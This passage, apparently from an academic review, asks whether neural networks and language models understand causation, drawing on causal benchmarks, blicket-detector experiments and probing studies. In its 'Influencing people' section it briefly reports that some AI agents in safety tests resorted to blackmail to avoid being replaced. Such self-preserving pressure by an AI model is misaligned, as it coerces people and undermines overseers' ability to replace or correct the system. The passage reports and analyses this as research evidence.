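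CLadder is a better test because its questions still contain the graph and the probabilities after the names are replaced. But the replacement sometimes damaged these questions too. In the coffee question, "drinking" became X2 but "drink" did not change, so the question describes people who drink coffee and then asks what "X2 coffee" would do. Another question, as printed in the paper, originally asked whether taking a drug causes freckles, but the new version labels freckles X3 and asks about X2.

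Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar isn't the main cause of the losses, because the losses varied by subject. Accuracy on questions about interventions fell by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but rose by 8.8 for water. This suggests that the small models relied partly on training text about vaccines and smoking. The placeholders made almost no difference on CLadder questions that use invented words for names. This result is less informative because the models were already close to guessing on those questions and had little accuracy to lose.

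### Passing the test without the graph

The newest models no longer have trouble with unfamiliar names on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of newly generated questions right when allowed to reason first. It scored 94.1% on a version with nonsense names and 95.2% on one where the causal relations defied common sense. Without reasoning first, it scored 81.4% on the new questions.

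But Clarke and colleagues also show that one can do well on CLadder without using the graph. In many questions about interventions, it is enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". For one type of question about colliders, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and the presence of certain words. It scored 86.8%, higher than GPT-5.5 without reasoning. New names hardly affect a classifier like this, which has no access to the causal structure.

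Language models may have learned similar shortcuts, because CLadder questions have been public since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph, the accuracy of five recent models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted all the probabilities, the models still did better than guessing.

They conclude that the models are probably exploiting patterns in the questions, but the deletions alone don't establish this. Someone who is told only that the alarm rings more often for coffee drinkers, and has to answer yes or no, will sensibly say that coffee makes it more likely to ring. She is assuming the simplest graph, which usually gives the right answer in CLadder. So the result shows that most of the questions can be answered without the graph, but it doesn't show that the models would ignore a graph that changed the answer.

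Other results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but it was almost always wrong when Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. Neither change affects the causal problem.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%, about chance, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 93.4% of one type of CLadder counterfactual correctly, so it is odd that it did no better than GPT-3.5 on CounterBench. One would want to rule out a problem with the prompt or the answer key before drawing conclusions about causal reasoning.

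### Changing one letter for another

In Corr2Cause, another well-known benchmark, the solver has to work out the causal structure. A simple problem of this kind says that A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and asks whether it follows that A directly causes C. If no other variables are involved and the independence is not a numerical coincidence, it does. The only graph that fits is the collider

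A → C ← B

Now suppose instead that A and B are correlated, but become independent once we know C. Three graphs fit:

A → C → B  
A ← C → B  
A ← C ← B

A directly causes C in only one of them, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Few of the proposed conclusions in Corr2Cause are valid, so researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted conclusions that are valid with the share of valid conclusions that the model accepts. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that random guessing scores 20 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 29. A smaller model trained on the benchmark scored 95, but its score fell to 55 when the problems were reworded. After similar training, GPT-3's score fell from 86 to 47 when only the variables' names changed.

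This drop is more damaging than the one on CLadder, because the original names carried no useful knowledge either. A person who can solve the problem for A, B and C can also solve it for X, Y and Z. The trained models still did better than guessing, but most of what they had learned depended on the particular wording.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar got much better results from reasoning models without training them on the benchmark. Their prompts explained a standard procedure for finding causal graphs, which removes the links between independent variables, identifies the colliders and then works out the direction of as many other links as it can. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when one prompt covered the whole procedure and 84 when each of four stages had its own prompt. A model that can follow this procedure can do something more general than recall particular sentences, although the researchers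 supplied the procedure.

### Stories told backwards

The causal structure of a story should also stay the same when its events are told in a different order. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) wrote stories about chains of events and asked GPT-4o whether one event caused another. Some stories started with the first cause and others with the last effect. In one of the backward stories, a charity fundraiser took place thanks to a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition.

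GPT-4o did very well on stories that mentioned causes before their effects. It did worse when effects came first, often treating the event mentioned first as the cause, and the problem was greater in longer stories. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help much. When it had to write down the whole causal graph, its graphs were as accurate for stories that put effects first as for those that put causes first. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers then gave it both the graph and the story.

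Conflict with background knowledge had a similar effect. In stories assembled from real sentences, GPT-4o correctly judged 90.9% of causal relations that fit its background knowledge, but only 52.1% of those that conflicted with it, such as erosion of a stream bank leading to higher prices. When the researchers took the answers from GPT-4o's graphs instead, accuracy was 97.9% and 93.2%, respectively.

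Some of this difference may come from the question itself. If erosion leads through several steps to higher prices, it isn't obvious that erosion causes higher prices, since philosophers disagree about whether causes of causes are always causes. The graph only has to put the events in the right order. But this can't explain why telling the same kind of story backwards made GPT-4o less accurate. Those errors look avoidable, because GPT-4o seems to have been able to extract the structure but failed to use it.

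Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reach a more negative conclusion. In their terms, level-1 causal reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from memory or the text, while level-2 reasoning can work out new causal knowledge. To test for level 2, they wrote questions based on news published after the four models they tested had finished training. All four did worse on the main versions of the new test than on older benchmarks. On its harder version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% and Llama 2 about 50%.

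They conclude that the models can manage only level 1. But the harder version also included deliberately misleading causal claims, so its questions may have been more difficult as well as newer. Writing the same kind of questions about news from before the models' training ended could separate the two effects. If the models did just as badly on those, unfamiliarity wouldn't be the explanation.

Chi and colleagues also argue that predicting each word from the words before it makes level-2 reasoning difficult, because sentences often mention effects before causes. But people also read from beginning to end, and they can understand from "The street is wet because it rained" that the rain caused the wet street, even though the sentence mentions the rain second.

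### The same choice in two settings

A causal model should also apply to situations that look different but have the same structure. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this for the causes of people's actions. In one set of stories, Jason can take fruit from a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket. GPT-4o had to predict his choice from what he likes and what he thinks each contains. In the other set, he is at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. The film that starts sooner corresponds to the nearby box, and the kinds of film to the kinds of fruit.

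In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model that took Jason's beliefs, desires and costs into account. But its predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its inferences about what Jason believed correlated fairly well across settings (0.78), but its inferences about what he wanted hardly correlated (0.18).

The two settings are less alike than the comparison requires. Someone might expect Jason to cross a room to avoid oranges but not to wait another 85 minutes to avoid a romance, and Muchovej and colleagues didn't test whether people's predictions would also match across the two settings. A further test avoids this problem. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's choice that he likes apples, it should predict the same choice when told that he likes apples. Its inferences and predictions were often inconsistent in this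 way, even within one setting. This is better evidence that GPT-4o lacked a single causal model of Jason's mind, though the test covered only one version, from May 2024.

### Content effects in people

People's reasoning depends on content too. For example, the argument "all dogs are pets and some pets bark, so some dogs bark" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning about goldfish would conclude that some goldfish bark. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

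Removing familiar content can have a bigger effect. In Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Hardly anyone gets it right when the rule is about letters and numbers, but Griggs and Cox (1982) found that most people did when it was about the legal drinking age. Critics have pointed out that checking whether people obey a rule may be a different task from checking whether a statement is true. The CRASS questions have a similar problem, because replacing the nouns changed more than the wording.

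The effects of content on people's reasoning are at least as large as most of those in language models. People were 33 points less likely to accept a valid argument when its conclusion was unbelievable, while GPT-4o lost 39 points on unexpected causal relations and the average loss on CLadder was only about 7 points. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same logic tasks, and both did better when the content supported the right answer.

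The parity argument therefore applies to sensitivity to content in general, but these experiments test logic, and the effect sizes are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would give people and models the same causal problems in two versions, one with familiar names and one with short, distinct labels used consistently. Both groups would need time to work out their answers. People would probably do worse with X1 and X2 than with smoking and cancer, so the comparison should measure whether people and models lose a similar share of their lead over guessing.

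Evans and colleagues also found that people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion. Both belief and logical structure had a large influence on their judgments.

### Training on causal simulators

If a model can learn to handle unfamiliar names, did it ever lack the concept of causation? In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on simulators, which are short computer programs that calculate each variable from its causes. The variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model had to say what would happen to all of them if someone changed one, or what would have happened if someone had changed one in a past case. Running the program gives the right answer, so the researchers could produce as many problems as they liked. They trained the model on its own correct solutions, starting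 with two variables and working up to eight.

| Model | New simulators with nonsense names | Medical simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Small model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The training never included medical simulators, so the improvement on medical problems can't come from medical facts. The model must have learned something that still applies when the names change. It also improved when the medical problems were written in ordinary prose instead of code. This is better evidence of a general procedure than the high scores of models trained on Corr2Cause, which fell sharply when the wording changed.

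The small model's improvement doesn't show that it had the concept before training or acquired it during training. Training on tens of thousands of problems can create an ability as well as reveal an existing one, just as a statistics course can. But the model can predict the effect of an intervention in these programs by replacing one line of code and working out what the rest does, and someone could learn to do this without realising that the variables stood for causes. The trained model also still got most of the problems wrong.

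GPT-5.5 scored 16 points lower with nonsense names than with medical ones, which is surprising after its success on CLadder. The nonsense and medical simulators are different programs, so the nonsense ones may be harder. Still, it is too early to say that unfamiliar names no longer affect the strongest models.

### Telling a fragile ability from a missing one

We can separate the effect of causal structure from the effect of wording by varying both. Suppose we use the Murcia figures to tell a system how likely rain is with and without prayer, then ask whether making the church pray would make rain more likely. The correct answer is no if the graph has drought causing both prayer and rain, and yes if it has only prayer causing rain. We then ask the same two questions with placeholders instead of the variables' names.

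The table shows how often three imaginary systems might answer yes.

| System | Names, common cause | Names, direct cause | Placeholders, common cause | Placeholders, direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile reasoner | 5% | 60% | 35% | 70% |
| Compares the two probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relies on beliefs about prayer | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The fragile reasoner tends to reject the claim that prayer causes rain and makes mistakes with placeholders, but it still answers yes more often when the graph supports that answer. The other two systems ignore the graph. One of them compares probabilities and would pass any test that only changed the names, so passing such a test doesn't show that a system uses the graph.

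GPT-4o's mistakes about stories look more like a fragile reasoner's, because it could usually write down the right graph even when it answered badly. A person who made mistakes about a complicated story but could draw an accurate diagram of it would still have the concept of causation. GPT-4o's diagrams don't prove that it has the concept, but they make its wrong answers weaker evidence against it. The models trained on Corr2Cause come closer to ignoring the causal structure, since changing the letters that named the variables removed most of their advantage over guessing.

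Yu and Zhou's small models are harder to classify. With placeholders, they did little better than guessing, so structure could have influenced their answers only slightly. But they had to answer immediately, and some of the questions were garbled. If they still did no better after working through clear questions, and changing the graph didn't affect their answers whatever names were used, that would be strong evidence of a disqualifying error.

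CLadder scores can't show whether the strongest models use the causal graph, because too many of the questions have the same answer when the graph is ignored. A better test would use questions where comparing the probabilities gives the wrong answer, and would change only the graph to reverse the correct answer.

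## Can networks discover causes by intervening, and use what they know?

In CLadder and similar tests, a network receives the causal facts and answers in words. People also show that they understand causes by choosing an action because of what it would change. If causes are ways of changing their effects, as Woodward holds, a network with the concept of causation should also be able to choose actions for this reason when it has the chance to act.

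### The blicket detector

Psychologists study this ability with a blicket detector, a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so the only way to identify them is to see how the detector responds. Some detectors follow an OR rule and light up for any one blicket, while others follow an AND rule and light up only for blickets placed together.

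Suppose that two of three objects, A, B and C, are blickets, and that the machine could follow either rule. That makes six possibilities. A player starts by putting A on the machine alone. If it lights up, the rule is OR and A is a blicket, which leaves two possibilities. If it stays dark, four possibilities remain, because A might not be a blicket or the machine might need a pair. Researchers measure the value of a test by its information gain:

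gain = log₂(possibilities before ÷ possibilities after)

The gain is 1.58 bits if the machine lights up and 0.58 bits if it doesn't. A player who starts with this move and then chooses well needs three tests in all to identify an AND machine, but often only two for an OR machine.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five play with an on-screen version for as long as they liked. On average, the children turned the machine on in less than half a minute but experimented for about three minutes in total, so they were not playing only to make it light up. Among children who had first watched two other machines, one following each rule, 71% produced enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of those who had seen only ambiguous demonstrations.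 Their final answers were far from perfect, but they called real blickets "blickets" more often than other objects.

The children ran more tests than an ideal player would. About two thirds of them tried the same objects in a different order, and about one in six checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it. Such tests are useless if OR and AND are the only possible rules, but the children couldn't be sure that order didn't matter. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering more ways the machine might work than the experiment allowed for. Extra tests can therefore come from considering more causal possibilities, so a network that needs fewer tests doesn't necessarily understand causes better.

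### Learning to experiment from rewards

Pearl doubted that reinforcement learning could teach a program anything about actions it had never tried. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on the general task of finding out how a new system works. Each system had five variables with randomly chosen causal links between them, and one variable was always hidden. The network had four steps to gather information. The computer then set one variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that now had the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

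Every round used a new system, so memorizing the answers to earlier ones didn't help. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 causal graphs that had not appeared in training, even under different variable labels.

The task rewards players who distinguish observing a value from setting it. Suppose that raising A lowers B by the same amount, and that raising either A or B lowers C by the same amount. If the computer sets B to −5, C rises to about 5 and A stays near 0, so C is the right choice. A player who treated the −5 as an observation would infer that A and C were both probably about 2.5, and would have no reason to choose one over the other.

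Dasgupta and colleagues trained several versions of the network. One could only observe. At each step it chose a variable and saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5. It still earned more than the best possible player who relied on correlations alone, but only when the variable that the computer set had causes of its own, which is when observing a value and setting it have different implications. A second version, which could set variables itself, did better than the first when a hidden common cause was involved, though its overall advantage was small. A third version had to say which variable would have been highest if the previous step had gone differently. It did better than a network without access to the random variation in that step, but only where the variation affected the answer. All three versions earned more when they chose their own tests than when the computer chose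 at random.

The observing network doesn't refute the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because its training gave it causal information. Its rewards depended on interventions. The variables also came in a fixed order, with links running only from earlier ones to later ones, so the network could learn the direction of causation before it saw a new system. In Cartwright's terms, causes went in, but nobody wrote them into the network as rules, and it learned to use them on graphs it had not been trained on. The network learned much more than a stored score for each action, although what it learned only had to work in one small, artificial world.

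Other networks failed on the blicket detector. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained networks by reinforcement learning for up to three million steps. An overhypothesis is a belief about how a whole class of systems works, such as that these machines need pairs. When the researchers left some machines out of training, the networks did badly on them. The networks could quickly tell an AND machine from an OR machine, but they couldn't identify which objects were blickets. The researchers suggest that the networks had mostly memorized the machines they trained on, but add that there were only a handful to learn from. Dasgupta's network trained on tens of thousands of graphs, so these networks may have failed because their training lacked variety, not because such networks can't learn the task.

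### Learning to experiment from recordings

A network that learns from rewards has acted during its training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a network could learn to experiment without acting at all until it was tested. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. A computer program, the expert, received a new system of five variables, A to E, in each round. It set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then used the results to choose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most.
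2. A network learned to predict the expert's next action from recordings of these rounds. It took no actions of its own and received no rewards.
3. In all the recordings, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because of another variable.
4. After training, the network acted for itself on systems in which E depended mainly on D or on something that worked through D.

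The network earned close to the highest possible reward. It would have failed if it had only learned from the recordings that D was useless for changing E. Its choices were also closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler strategies. Two of these relied on correlations, one repeated whatever had produced the highest value of the target, and one repeated whatever had produced the biggest change in it.

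Experimenting was easy here, because the expert always went through the variables one after another, but using the results was difficult. In a second experiment, a cue marked which five of ten variables mattered. The network tested exactly those five, once each, even for combinations of five that had never appeared in the recordings. It had learned to choose its tests, though only with the help of the cue.

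Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They gave it a written description of a game in which the player had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The player could use a magic wand to change one feature of an object and see what happened. The prompt contained four examples, in which only two of the features ever mattered. Chinchilla could generalise to games in which the third feature mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

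These results are compatible with the claim that observation yields only correlation, because that claim is about data from a world in which nobody intervenes, and the network watched an expert intervening. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment do not turn into observational data when we read about them instead of doing the experiment ourselves. The network also had to intervene when it was tested, and couldn't have succeeded just by watching.

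The experiments don't challenge Pearl's argument about a network that sees only Murcia's rainfall records, but they count against the idea that a learner must act to learn how to find causes. Reports of interventions in ordinary text could teach a language model something similar, though the recordings were much cleaner than text. The expert never drew a bad conclusion, whereas people write about useless prayers and miracle cures as well as careful trials. Lampinen and colleagues expect that networks with some active training will usually learn better strategies.

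Imitation had failed in the blicket study by Kosoy and Chan's team, but the simplest network they tried had no memory, so it couldn't use the results of earlier tests, however good the player it copied. When the researchers made an imitating network with a memory explore for 15 steps before answering, its average reward rose from 0.16 to 2.37 out of a possible 3.

### Language models as experimenters

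*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A language model could move one object on or off the machine at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. The models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four and tended to do worse under the AND rule than the OR rule. A simple program that always made the most informative next move solved every game, so the models could have found the evidence they needed.

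To see whether the models searched badly or reasoned badly, the researchers gave them complete records of that program's tests. All the models then did better on eight-object AND machines, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. Most of the models therefore both searched and reasoned badly.

Adults share the preference for OR. In an earlier experiment, four-year-olds and adults saw evidence that a machine followed the AND rule, then saw ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. The four-year-olds tended to apply the AND rule to the new objects, while the adults tended to fall back on OR. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, most answered like the adults.

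Adults make this mistake too, but a better reason to tolerate it is that the causal graph is the same under both rules, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine. The rules differ only in how the causes combine. Someone who wrongly assumes that either blicket is enough is still thinking about what turns the machine on. GX-Chen and colleagues also removed the bias by having a model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well under AND as under OR. It could evidently represent the AND rule but seldom considered it, which makes this an unforced error in Cummins's sense.

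*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a four-object version of the game and found that adults do better when they choose their own tests. The table shows how often adults and six language models correctly identified both the rule and the objects that worked the machine.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
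| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players on the AND rule, but they defined top players as people with perfect scores, which no model could have beaten. GPT-5 did better than adults in general, and it needed about as many tests when it succeeded (10.4 on average, against 11.2). The comparison is rough because the 24 games were six arrangements played four times each, with the model's randomness turned off. Still, GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and its results don't support the idea that language models can't learn causes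 by experiment.

Two further groups of adults didn't control the evidence they saw. Under the AND rule, adults who chose their tests and saw the results identified exactly the right objects 69% of the time. Adults who only watched someone else's tests did so 45% of the time. Those who proposed tests but saw the results of another player's tests did so 12% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing. They may have learned less because the results didn't answer their questions, or the mismatch may have confused them. Either way, adults often go wrong with evidence that someone else has chosen, so a language model's poor performance with another program's records doesn't count against it.

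Success with a blicket detector is also limited evidence because only the objects affect the machine. The player sees the same result when an object is already on the machine as she would if she put it there herself. A system that tracked only which objects go with the light would therefore do just as well as one that distinguished seeing from doing. To tell the two systems apart, an assistant could secretly control the light with a switch and put a red block on the machine whenever she was about to turn the light on. The block would then go with the light, but the player could not turn the light on by putting the block there. Scientists often face problems like this, and in *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created games for language-model agents with hidden common causes, biased samples and measurement errors.

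### Seeking control

The children kept playing after the machine lit up, and nobody rewarded them for it. Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, propose that people learn about causes partly by seeking control over their surroundings. Computer scientists call this kind of control empowerment, and measure it by how much an agent's choice of action tells us about the outcome:

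I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

where H is again uncertainty in bits, and the agent's empowerment is the highest value it could reach by varying its actions. Imagine a machine with four buttons, each of which produces its own colour. Someone who presses them equally often has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of control. If every button produces a random colour, she has 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and if every button produces red, she has 0 − 0 = 0. She needs outcomes that vary and that depend on what she does.

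In the experiments, children and adults chose between machines that differed in these ways. When asked to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults picked the machine that controlled size. Both groups preferred controllable variety when they had a goal, but shifted towards the random machine when choosing something to play with. Yiu and colleagues think that a better causal model gives a learner more control, and that trying to gain control reveals more of the causal structure.

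Seeking control could also help answer Pearl's question of where a learner's causal assumptions come from. In Murcia, prayer is correlated with rain only because the church prays during droughts. An agent that chose freely when to pray would find that its choices were unrelated to rain, and would look for something else to try. It would learn from interventions without first needing the concept of an intervention.

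But a learner might understand only the causes it can control itself, like a rat that doesn't realise another rat could work the lever too. People also understand causes that nobody can control, such as the Moon's effect on the tides. A network that sought control would have to extend what it learned to such cases before we credited it with the concept of causation. A language model might instead have acquired the concept by reading about interventions, in which case it would not need to start by seeking control as children do.

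### What adapting to change requires

Perhaps any agent that copes well enough with change has to know about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result of this kind that holds whatever the agent's design or training.

Suppose a farmer in the imaginary Murcia can pay 4 to cover her hay, which is worth 10 and would be destroyed by rain. She should cover it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.4. Normally she should cover it when the church prays, because the probability of rain is then 0.52. If she learns that a coin toss now decides whether the church prays, she should leave the hay uncovered, because the probability of rain is 0.32 whether or not the church prays. If prayer caused rain, she should still cover the hay whenever the coin made the church pray. So we can tell from a good farmer's choices which causal graph she is acting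 on.

We can recover her probabilities too. Suppose that, on top of the coin toss, someone seeds the clouds with probability *q* and that seeding guarantees rain. The probability of rain becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.32

which passes 0.4 when *q* is about 0.12. If she starts covering her hay at that point, she must be acting as if rain had a probability of 0.32 without the seeding.

The theorem generalises this method under several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that influence its reward, just as covering hay doesn't affect the weather. Different circumstances must call for different decisions, since a farmer who should cover her hay every day reveals nothing by doing so. The agent must also find out what has changed, and choose well under a very wide range of changes to those variables, including random mixtures of changes. If it always makes the best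 decision, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that matter to its reward. If it is only nearly optimal, they are enough to work out an approximate version, which improves as the agent's mistakes get smaller.

Richens and Everitt conclude that such an agent must have learned a causal model, but they prove only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour. An enormous lookup table listing the right decision for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem, and few people would say that a lookup table thinks. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any existing network can handle enough changes.

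It is more useful for finding mistakes that matter. An agent with no causal model at all must make bad decisions under some changes, and we can predict which changes. A farmer who knew only how often prayer and rain occur together would do well until the coin tosses began, and would then cover her hay needlessly. A network's bad decisions are better evidence of a disqualifying error if they cluster in such cases than if the same number are scattered at random. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that there may be a version of Pearl's ladder for agents, in which more demanding kinds of adaptation require more causal knowledge.

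### Influencing people

People often use words to influence others. Tiehen, who denies that language models understand causes, treats this as a test of whether they do. He accepts that they do fairly well on problems about what people believe, but thinks they rely on a different mechanism from ours. A system with a causal theory of minds would understand that words change beliefs and that beliefs lead to actions. It should therefore use words to influence people in pursuit of its goals, and Tiehen thinks language models don't do this.

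That is hard to maintain as a general claim about what networks do. In persuasion experiments, language models have matched and sometimes outperformed people. In safety tests, some AI agents have resorted to blackmail, for example to avoid being replaced.

Persuading people doesn't require understanding how persuasion works. Some orchids attract male bees by looking and smelling like female bees, without understanding anything about bees. A language model is trained on a great deal of persuasive writing, and could have learned which words tend to come before agreement. Changing someone's mind at an experimenter's request also doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. An agent that turned to pressure because a polite request had failed would be better evidence of goals, since it would have picked a new means to the same end.

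A model that never tried to influence anyone could still understand people, just as a hermit can know how flattery works and have no use for it. Developers also train their models to be helpful and harmless, which may discourage the models from manipulating people whether or not they know how.

A more informative experiment would vary whether messaging someone could get an agent what it wants. Suppose the agent wants a program's maintainer to accept its code, and learns that she no longer has the authority to accept it. If the agent understands how its messages are supposed to get the code accepted, it should stop pressing her and find out who took over. If it has only learned which messages tend to precede success, it will probably keep writing to her. The researchers could then tell the agent that she has the authority after all but can't read English, in which case it should write to her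 again in a language she understands.

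## Is there an inner representation of causal structure?

Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the choices of an agent that adapts well to change, but the agent itself might not contain one. To find out whether a network represents causes, researchers have to examine its activations.

Their findings are easy to misread, because a network can represent a domain that has causal structure without representing any relation in it as causal. A weather map shows where a cold front is and where it is raining, but nothing on it represents the front as causing the rain. Similarly, a network could have accurate states for drought, prayer and rain, but no state for the fact that drought leads to the other two.

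### Othello-GPT

The best-known network of this kind learned Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. A new tile flips any straight line of the opponent's tiles between it and another of the player's own tiles, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one tile.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of Othello games, which list the squares where players placed their tiles but not the tiles' changing colours. According to Millière and Buckner, later work by Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes could still recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the rules on the edited board.

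Othello-GPT therefore meets the information and use conditions, since it carries information about the board and uses it. But this doesn't show that it represents causes. Placing a tile makes other tiles turn over, and the edits don't show whether the network represents the move as causing that change or only keeps track of where the tiles are. Researchers often call such edits "causal interventions", which can wrongly suggest that the edited state represents causation. An edit shows that an internal state affects the network's output, and it could show the same about a state that represents whether a noun is plural.

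Othello-GPT also seems to have no single, coherent method for working out the board. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that it combines many separate rules, each covering a narrow range of situations, and that some of these rules conflict. This is compatible with the probe results, since many crude rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board. But it suggests that the network relies on what Shea calls content-specific steps instead of a general procedure. There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to play out possible sequences of moves and see what each move would lead to before choosing one.

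Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how far networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned each Othello position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. A network that relied on the board position should give the same answer for all sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. They also trained networks on ordinary questions about the board, such as which colour has more tiles.

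The table compares a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights. In the first two columns, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

| Transformer | Same answer for the same position | Different answers for different positions | Accuracy on which colour has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
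| Already trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Vafa and colleagues found that training on the game made the transformer worse at telling different positions apart and no better at treating identical positions alike. It tended to group together positions that allow the same legal moves. They take this as evidence that the network had learned what it needed to predict moves, but not the state of the board.

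But an experienced player who had to learn arbitrary labels for positions might also group them by the moves they allow, because those matter in the game. Learning Othello also made the transformer much better at telling which colour had more tiles, which depends on the whole board. The network evidently had useful information about the board, even if it didn't rely on that information when learning arbitrary labels.

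### Orbits and the force behind them

Vafa and colleagues' main example has a clearer causal law behind it. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, each describing the planets around a sun, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict where planets would be, because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

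*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the true force and had it predict the force in other cases. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

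The network couldn't infer a planet's mass from its positions alone, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, the network only had to work out how the force varied with distance, but it still failed to do so.

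They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and a physics student might not guess it either. The result is weak evidence that the models lacked a concept of force, and even weaker evidence that they lacked one of causation.

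The orbit network may also have failed because the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network a separate token for each, so it had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that it had learned this only roughly. A network needs accurate distances to work out a force that depends on them.

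Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. When a network could use the last 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse off its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the shape less accurately (about 0.9).

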